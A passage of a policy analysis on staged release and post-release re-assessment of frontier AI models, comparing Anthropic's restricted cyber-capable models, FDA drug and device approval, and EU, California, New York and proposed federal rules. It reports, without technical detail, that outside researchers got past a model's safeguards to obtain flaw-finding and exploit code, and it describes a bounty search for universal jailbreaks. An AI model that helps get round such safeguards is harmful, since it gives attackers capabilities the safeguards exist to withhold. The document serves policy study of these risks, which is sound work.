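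On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this decision. The company changed its plans because of the capability it had measured, but no rule, not even a voluntary one, had specified in advance what it should do or when the restriction could end.

### Access for defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Automated monitors looked for misuse but didn't block any requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

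Despite the vetting, a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They kept using it, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. A developer that vets its customers also has to secure every supplier with access to the model.

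In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The table gives its figures for these projects as of May 22.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Model estimated to be serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
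| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a check. Only 14 percent had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers had not had long to respond and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

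No laboratory test could have produced this finding, which also suggests a condition for ending the stage. If access is limited so that defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar model, it makes sense to track the share of serious flaws that have patches. Anthropic's stated condition for wider release, however, concerned its own safeguards.

### General release, suspension and return

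On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class, and described its safeguards as robust enough. The company had been improving its safeguards for months, so it may have finished. But because it had described the necessary standard only in general terms, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had fallen.

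Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. Requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities go to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic gave its vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 330 hours. The calculation treats every hour as an equal and independent attempt, which is generous because some attackers will be more skilled than the testers. A model with hundreds of millions of users could quickly attract another 1,000 hours of attacks. The AI Security Institute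 had already made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic didn't expect to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

Three days after the release, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality, it cut off access for everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5.

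Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the restrictions had caused an 18-day interruption and that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

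A developer can withdraw a hosted model from all users in an evening. Withdrawing it from only some users is harder and requires knowing beforehand who they are. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers quickly, American hospitals and power companies might have kept the model they were using to repair their systems.

The stages have since become permanent tiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. This resembles the division between over-the-counter and prescription drugs, where the restriction lasts as long as the product is on sale.

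### When the weights are public

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. An AI governance researcher told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai released the weights on August 25, slightly ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

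Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. In an assessment of the previous version, CAISI, the U.S. government's center for testing AI, noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. Two weeks of work on safeguards is therefore much less useful for downloadable weights than for a hosted service. The two-week delay could still help defenders find and repair flaws, but serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about that long to patch on average.

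How much danger the release created is uncertain. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports Anthropic's judgment that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as its own restricted models and has weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites more reassuring evidence about another open-weight model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

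If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 is comparable to its model, its staged release gave defenders about twenty weeks before anyone could download a model at that level. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level in 6 to 12 months. One developer's caution gives defenders time only until a less cautious developer catches up, so a law that requires staged release has to cover both to do much good.

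### How a drug earns approval

An American drug company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. The FDA has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't, the trial can begin once an ethics board agrees.

According to the FDA, Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is used to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates implies that about 6 percent of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases, so most never reach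 the market.

Independent monitoring boards can see a trial's results while the company and the doctors still don't know which patients received the drug. In December 2006, the board overseeing a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 people reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial immediately. Formally, a board only recommends stopping, but a company that ignored the recommendation would risk having the FDA halt the trial.

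Boards usually agree on their rules for stopping before the trial starts, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a board checked the results for a drug that did nothing five times, using the usual 5 percent standard each time, it would wrongly find an effect about 14 percent of the time. One common rule requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors at the first of five checks and about 2 at the last. AI laws that require a test every few months create the same problem, and drafters could use the same correction.

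To approve a drug, the FDA must find substantial evidence that it works for its stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. After approval, the company must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days.

These later duties exist because even a large trial can miss rare harms. By the formula used above for rare misbehavior, a side effect that never appears among 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000. If 20 million people took the drug, that would be 20,000 cases. An increase in an already common illness is even harder to detect, because doctors have no reason to suspect the drug in any single case.

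### Selling first and confirming later

In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases without good treatments. A company can sell its drug after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. AI capability tests are similarly surrogates for the harm a model could do.

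Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow staged approval can be. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women. Among those who took it, 36 percent gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. It found no meaningful difference between the groups. On the drug, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo.

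FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal. The FDA held a hearing in October 2022 and withdrew the approval in April 2023. By then the drug had been on the market for 12 years, including four after the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

Many other confirmatory trials ran late. In 2022, the inspector general of the U.S. health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the program began. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The longest delay was nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 of the drugs with overdue trials.

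Finished trials have not always settled whether a drug helps. In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. For 20 of them, or 43 percent, confirmatory trials showed that the drug extended life or improved its quality. The FDA still gave regular approval to 29, partly because it accepted other measures of benefit. Companies withdrew ten, and seven remained unresolved.

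Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. There is some evidence for requiring trials to start before approval. In a 2022 analysis of cancer drugs that eventually lost their approval, FDA oncologists found that withdrawal took a median of just under four years if the confirmatory trial had already begun at approval, and just over seven if it hadn't.

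Makena's history suggests that starting a confirmatory trial early may not be enough to get results quickly. The drug's trial began in 2009, before approval, and still took nine years. Approval made the evidence harder to collect. Once American doctors could prescribe the drug, few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

### Ordering a study after approval

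Before 2007, the FDA had few options when worrying evidence appeared about a drug already on sale. This became clear with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 patients took it without a clear increase in heart attacks. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 people found heart attacks in 0.4 percent of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller.

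Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Nobody could rule this out, because the trial had no placebo group. The FDA could ask for another study or threaten to withdraw the drug, but it couldn't order Merck to do the study. Even changing the label required negotiation, and the new warning didn't appear until April 2002.

A trial of about 2,600 patients tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes or similar events occurred in 46 patients taking the drug, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the first warning. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet* that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

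In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the missing power to make companies study their drugs after approval, in section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can order a study when it approves a drug, or later if it learns of "new safety information" about a serious risk. That information can come from trials, side-effect reports, published research or the FDA's monitoring of health records. The agency must first find that existing reports and monitoring won't answer the question, and it can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study wouldn't be enough. The company must then propose a timetable and report on its progress.

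A company can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if it keeps violating the order. Rofecoxib brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, so the largest fine would have equaled about a day and a half of sales.

The power has produced useful evidence. In 2011, the FDA ordered makers of a class of asthma drugs to run five large trials because earlier research had linked the drugs to deaths. The trials found no significant increase in serious events when patients took the drugs with an inhaled steroid. In December 2017, more than six years after the order, the FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combined products.

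Compliance overall has been mixed. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies attached to drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. These figures include voluntary commitments and studies required under other laws, so they don't measure compliance with section 505(o)(3) alone. Before the 2007 law, the FDA had reported that about 65 percent of its open requests for drug studies had not begun. That count left out finished studies, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

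### How well the comparison fits AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and then get a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They think this system would fit frontier AI badly if lawmakers simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread, and many parties share in building and using it.

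Events in 2026 confirmed that the product is hard to define. A drug company has to seek approval for the compound it tested. Anthropic gathered most of its evidence from vetted users of Mythos Preview, but it released Fable 5, a newer model with different safeguards, and changed those safeguards within a month. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model but pose different risks. A license would therefore have to cover the model, its safeguards and its permitted users together, and specify which changes require new evidence.

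It is hard to design the equivalent of a Phase 3 trial for an AI model because its potential harms are uncertain. A drug has a stated use, and its trial usually has one main endpoint chosen in advance, although doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved. Hackers also deliberately adapt to safeguards, which has no equivalent in human biology. A low rate of successful attacks during testing therefore predicts future attacks less reliably than a low rate of side effects in a drug trial predicts future side effects.

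A patient who takes a drug accepts some danger in return for a likely benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model behind it. A regulator therefore can't rely on informed consent in the same way. Responsibility is also divided among more parties. In Mythos Preview's first three months, the unauthorized access apparently came through a contractor, and volunteer maintainers had to repair many of the flaws the model found.

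Another problem is that AI models are released much faster than drug trials are completed. Mythos Preview went from internal use to vetted users in six weeks, and a model of its class reached the public nine weeks later. The asthma trials took longer than ChatGPT has existed. If a law required a study of a model that took as long as a drug trial, few people would still be using the model when the study finished.

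In some respects, a hosted model is easier to regulate than a drug. The FDA learns about many side effects only if a doctor or patient decides to report them, but a developer can keep a record of every request. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, while the FDA took four years to remove Makena after its trial failed. With a hosted model, the more likely mistake may be withdrawing it too quickly on weak evidence. That is an argument for short suspensions while an independent reviewer checks the finding.

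Companies are most willing to produce evidence while they still need permission to sell, which is the clearest lesson from the drug record. AI legislators could therefore require record-keeping, contracts with outside testers and a working way to restrict particular groups of users before general release, much as the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way. They could also make the permission expire unless the developer delivers the promised evidence on time. The developer would then suffer from any delay, as patients and insurers did in the Makena case.

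None of these tools works once a developer has published the weights. A regulator can still order a study, but can't withdraw the model if the results are bad. The evidence has to come before the weights are published. Testers need a version without safeguards and the freedom to train it further, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and train it further too.

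## Re-assessing a model after release, and the record of software regulation

A developer's safety assessment describes a model, its safeguards and its users as they were when testing ended. AI laws can require the developer to repeat the assessment on a set date, after the developer changes the model or the way it is offered, or after someone learns something new about an unchanged model.

New evidence is the hardest of these triggers to write into a rule. A developer knows the date and when it ships an update, but nothing marks the moment when an unnoticed ability becomes important. Ansari notes that people outside the company may also build the tools and memory that make a model more powerful.

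| Reason to re-assess | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | Updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the developer's framework, and regular summaries of any assessments of internal use | The same, plus an outside assessment at least every six months for the largest developers |
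| The developer changes something | Full assessment before the change reaches the market, if it undermines the earlier safety case | New public report when a "substantially modified" version comes out | New public report, and the government may order an extra assessment of the largest developers |
| New evidence about an unchanged model | Updated report within a "reasonable" time | Nothing, unless the evidence amounts to an incident | Outside assessor's report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds, for the largest developers |

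In California and New York, a model can stay on sale for years without a new risk assessment, as long as it causes no reportable incident, the developer doesn't substantially modify it, and the developer's own framework doesn't require a new assessment.

### Continuing duties under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules. Measure 1.2 requires a developer to keep assessing a model throughout its life. The developer chooses and justifies trigger points in advance, such as a date, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more inference compute or access to a new tool. At each trigger point, it runs what Samwald and colleagues call "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be fully automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer may have to test more widely or repeat the full assessment.

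Because these tests cost little to run, a developer can repeat them often enough to notice gradual changes. They are much worse at finding an ability that nobody thought to look for. To find such abilities, the Code relies mainly on monitoring after release, which Measure 3.5 requires. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting users' feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model.

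The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must be able to see any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The developer can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These rights give outsiders a good reason to keep testing the model after release, when the developer's best testers have probably moved on to the next one. The developer can withhold this access if the model counts as at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the process.

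Measure 7.6 turns what the developer learns into a duty. Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the developer had said would invalidate its explanation has come about
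- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, perhaps through post-training, new tools or more inference compute
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better tests or other evidence suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

The last example covers undiscovered abilities because it applies even if the model hasn't changed. If a new test shows that a year-old model can do much more than earlier tests found, its developer may have to update the report.

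Each update requires a full assessment, although the developer can reuse any parts that are still sound. If the developer has deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. It then has five business days to send the finished update to the AI Office. This deadline can be extended by up to 15 business days if the AI Office has received an interim report and thinks the developer is acting in good faith.

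So the firmest deadline applies to improvements the developer planned, and the loosest to unwelcome discoveries about a model already in use. This is understandable, because nobody can predict how long it will take to investigate a surprise. The Code also forbids a developer to keep offering a model once the developer has found its risks unacceptable. But the ban depends on the developer reaching that conclusion, and until then the AI Office may not know there is anything to investigate.

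### Exceptions to the six-month update

For its most capable models, a developer must send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing seems wrong. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. Read literally, this excuses a developer whose model has had an undetected dangerous ability all along, because the model itself hasn't changed. The developer would still have to update the report once somebody found the ability, but skipping the six-monthly assessment removes one of the best chances of finding it.

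A developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This lets its testers concentrate on the new model, but the old one may stay on sale, and the Code has no rule for a delayed launch. A company that releases models as close together as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may rarely have to do a six-monthly update, because each model will usually no longer be among its most capable when the update is due.

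The final exception is for models that count as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

### What counts as a substantial modification

American legislators have focused more on changes that developers make to their models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a new public report whenever a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it doesn't define the phrase. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report.

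This is flexible, and the developer probably knows better than anyone which changes affect risk. But one company could publish a report after every round of reinforcement learning while another did so only when it gave the model a new name, and both could be complying. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also publish the report, but they don't need a framework, so neither the statute nor a document of their own defines "substantially" for them. This matters less because their reports need cover only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Only large developers must summarize their risk assessments.

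New York copied this clause almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. For models used in-house, a developer that doesn't want to send summaries every three months needs the state office in New York to agree to another schedule, while in California it only has to give notice of one. In both states, the public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so a company can modify a model and use it internally without publishing a report.

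The FRONTIER bill's definition depends instead on changes in how a developer deploys a model. The examples in the U.S. House text, such as releasing weights or adding a feature, are sensible because each lets people do more with the same model. But a developer could give its model another month of reinforcement learning and offer the result through the same service on the same terms. That would change the model a good deal without obviously changing how the developer deploys it.

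Another clause, however, counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" toward training compute, which implies that further training is itself a substantial modification. A court might also treat the retrained version as a new model, which would need a report anyway. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could resolve the ambiguity when setting criteria, which would be due within 180 days of enactment.

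The definition is also circular. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, but the developer is usually trying to work out whether an assessment is necessary. A developer that decides it doesn't need one has also decided that it hasn't made a substantial modification.

Clauses triggered by a modification cannot cover an ability that users discover in an unchanged model, however broadly drafters define "modification". To cover it, a law needs a separate duty that begins when the ability is discovered.

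### The duty that could fill the gap

The FRONTIER bill contains such a duty, though only for developers above its highest revenue and spending thresholds. These companies would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" led the assessor to decide that its earlier finding of adequate protection was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the company and the government. The company would have a week to describe its response, and the assessor another week to say whether that response was adequate. The government would have both the company's response and the assessor's judgment of it about four weeks after the assessor's initial decision.

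The assessor would have a strong reason to report problems. The government could revoke the assessor's license if a model it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless the assessor had already reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections.

However, the seven days run from the assessor's decision, and the developer will often learn of a surprising result first. The bill gives the assessor access to whatever it reasonably asks for, but doesn't clearly require the developer to volunteer such a result, and the assessor can't easily ask for records of an experiment it doesn't know about. One added sentence requiring the developer to tell its assessor about these results within a few days would fix this.

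The duty to hire an assessor would also not take effect until a year after the first available one was licensed, and the licensing rules could take 180 days to write. Until then, and permanently for smaller developers, the bill would offer roughly the same protection as the state laws, which is incident reporting.

### The HAWK discovery

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. The U.S. government was considering a signature scheme called HAWK as a standard because it was designed to resist future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

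The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK is based. Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published research. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea, which was to use a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry could be used in an attack if it could be found efficiently, but hadn't known whether it was possible to find one.

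For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

The attack therefore needed about 67 million times less computation than expected. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). No deployed system used it.

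Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A developer would struggle to test for such abilities routinely. If a test contained 50 problems that each needed this much computing, one attempt at each would cost

50 × $100,000 = $5 million

A single attempt would cost about a tenth of the €1 million that the EU Code assumes a would-be model thief can spend. Few developers would spend that much at every trigger point, so some abilities will be affordable for an attacker with one target but too expensive for testers who have to cover many.

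Anthropic's other result shows how easily testers can miss an ability even when they look for it. The model was asked to improve on the best attacks against a simplified version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first it found nothing and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model lacked this ability. A researcher instead told it that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote its own working instructions and, after several more days and a few more prompts, found an attack between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best.

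*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post published the next day, judged the two results "very different in quality". A regulator would need enough expertise to make similar distinctions when deciding which discoveries should trigger a new assessment.

### Which duties the discovery would start

We assume that Mythos Preview was trained with enough compute for each of these laws to cover it. Anthropic had been offering the model to vetted partners since April and made the HAWK discovery without releasing a new version.

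It's uncertain whether the Code's duties applied to Mythos Preview in the EU. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that is unavailable in the EU but hacks software there. The firm thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the firm thought Project Glasswing probably didn't count as such testing. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the project's partners were mainly American companies and that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access. Anthropic extended access to more countries in June.

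The discovery was also evidence about Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it would have had to consider whether the result undermined its explanation of why Fable 5's risks were acceptable. Anthropic would have had to update its report if that explanation depended on the model being unable to find new flaws in encryption, but the result might have made little difference if it depended on filters that block requests about hacking. Anthropic also helped academics publish CryptanalysisBench, a new set of tests of models' ability to find such flaws. Under the Code, a material improvement in testing methods can also be a reason for an update.

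In California, the discovery would have triggered almost no obligations. It wasn't an incident under SB 53, because it involved no harm, theft, loss of control or deception. Anthropic hadn't released a modified model, and its policy had no threshold for hacking ability. If it assessed whether using the model internally posed a catastrophic risk, it would have sent the state a summary with its next regular submission.

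A much more dangerous discovery, such as a way to break a cipher that banks use every day, might have been treated the same way. SB 53 still wouldn't require an incident report until harm occurred. Its list of catastrophic risks includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't include giving a human hacker a new way to break encryption. The FRONTIER bill's list covers help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, a condition that a newly discovered attack would meet until somebody published it.

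| Law or code | What the HAWK discovery would start | What it would not start |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Consideration in the developer's continuing assessment, and an updated report if the earlier explanation relied on the model lacking this ability | Serious incident report |
| SB 53 | Possibly a mention in the next summary on internal use | New public report, incident report |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
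| FRONTIER bill, if enacted | Supplemental report, if the outside assessor decided that an earlier finding no longer held | New public report, incident report |

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its results to the U.S. government and industry partners, and then published them. American law didn't require any of this. Another developer could have kept the attack secret, at least until it had to decide what to put in a summary for California.

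Wider reporting of incidents wouldn't have made much difference. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, but Claude's discovery of cryptographic vulnerabilities wasn't a serious incident. The OECD's public monitor tracks hazards as well as incidents, and its AI-written entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) lists the discovery even though no production system was compromised. A law could cover hazards too, but officials would then have to sort through many more reports.

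### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement works for a scanner that the company redesigns every few years, but it works badly for software that the company could improve every few months by retraining it on new patients' data.

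A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. In 2020, the agency authorized software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, and the software's maker used such a plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, in the same legislation that tightened accelerated approval for drugs. The FDA published its final guidance on the plans for AI devices two years later.

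The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. The FDA advises it to list only a limited number of specific changes that it can test.
2. The manufacturer writes a protocol for making them. This covers the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, the scores the new version must reach, and how it will deliver the update. It also assesses the risks of each change and of the changes in combination.
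3. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the changes.
4. After approval, the manufacturer can release a change without asking again if it has followed the protocol and the new version has passed. If the new version fails, the plan doesn't authorize its release.

In an example from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, a manufacturer makes software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has permission, under a plan for future changes, to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. It then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. Because the plan didn't cover prediction, the manufacturer would need a new review before marketing the software for that purpose.

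This looks much like finding an unexpected ability in an AI model, but the FDA's requirement depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim about its product. A manufacturer that never mentions prediction has nothing to submit. That is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, because users mostly rely on it for its stated purpose. It would work poorly for dangerous AI abilities, which no developer would advertise and attackers can use anyway.

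Little public evidence shows how well the plans work. When the FDA approves a plan, it accepts the protocol, but the manufacturer normally records later changes in its own files without submitting them for review. This spares manufacturers repeated applications, which is the plans' main benefit, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the updates improved the device. The FDA can require a manufacturer to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan. An AI law could go further and require a short notice of every change, which would take the developer little effort.

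### A 24-hour clock for exploited software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to other devices, from phone apps to baby monitors. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Manufacturers must report malicious exploitation of a flaw in their product and severe incidents affecting the product's security.

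ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information and an initial assessment |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Final report on an exploited flaw |
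| One month after the 72-hour notification | Final report on a severe incident |

The manufacturer submits each report once, through a single online platform. The report goes to ENISA and to the national computer emergency team where the manufacturer is based. That team passes it on to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

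The early warning can be brief, so a manufacturer can send it before understanding what has happened. This avoids a problem with the EU Code, which sets a single deadline, a "reasonable amount of time", for both the first notice and the finished analysis.

Sending reports of unpatched flaws to so many officials is risky. In October 2023, dozens of security professionals warned in an open letter that governments would build up a store of information that spies might misuse and hackers might steal. The final Act allows the first national team to delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which a separate regulation defines. Legislators would face a similar choice about AI discoveries, since a stolen report on a new method of attack could help the thief.

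The reporting platform was operating by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The duty to report is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge whether the reports lead to faster repairs. Europe has had a similar deadline for longer. Since 2018, organizations have had to report leaks of personal data within 72 hours. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 such reports a day in the year to January 2025. A short deadline can evidently produce many reports, although far fewer organizations develop advanced AI than hold personal data.

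The Act wouldn't have required anyone to report the HAWK attack, because HAWK wasn't in any product and no criminal had used the attack. Even if Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a popular phone, the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline would start only when it learned that somebody was exploiting the flaw, though it could choose to report sooner. Waiting until somebody exploits a dangerous AI ability would usually be too late, so a law should count the deadline from when the developer discovers the ability.

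### What would work for AI models

Advance approval could work well for changes that AI developers plan. The AI entries below are illustrations.

| Part of the plan | Intensive-care software | General AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Fewer false alarms | Up to ten times more computing for each request |
| Test before release | Must detect at least as many unstable patients as before | Must stay below the alert level for every dangerous capability, with the extra computing |
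| Risk to consider | Missing some unstable patients | Helping with attacks that the tests don't cover |
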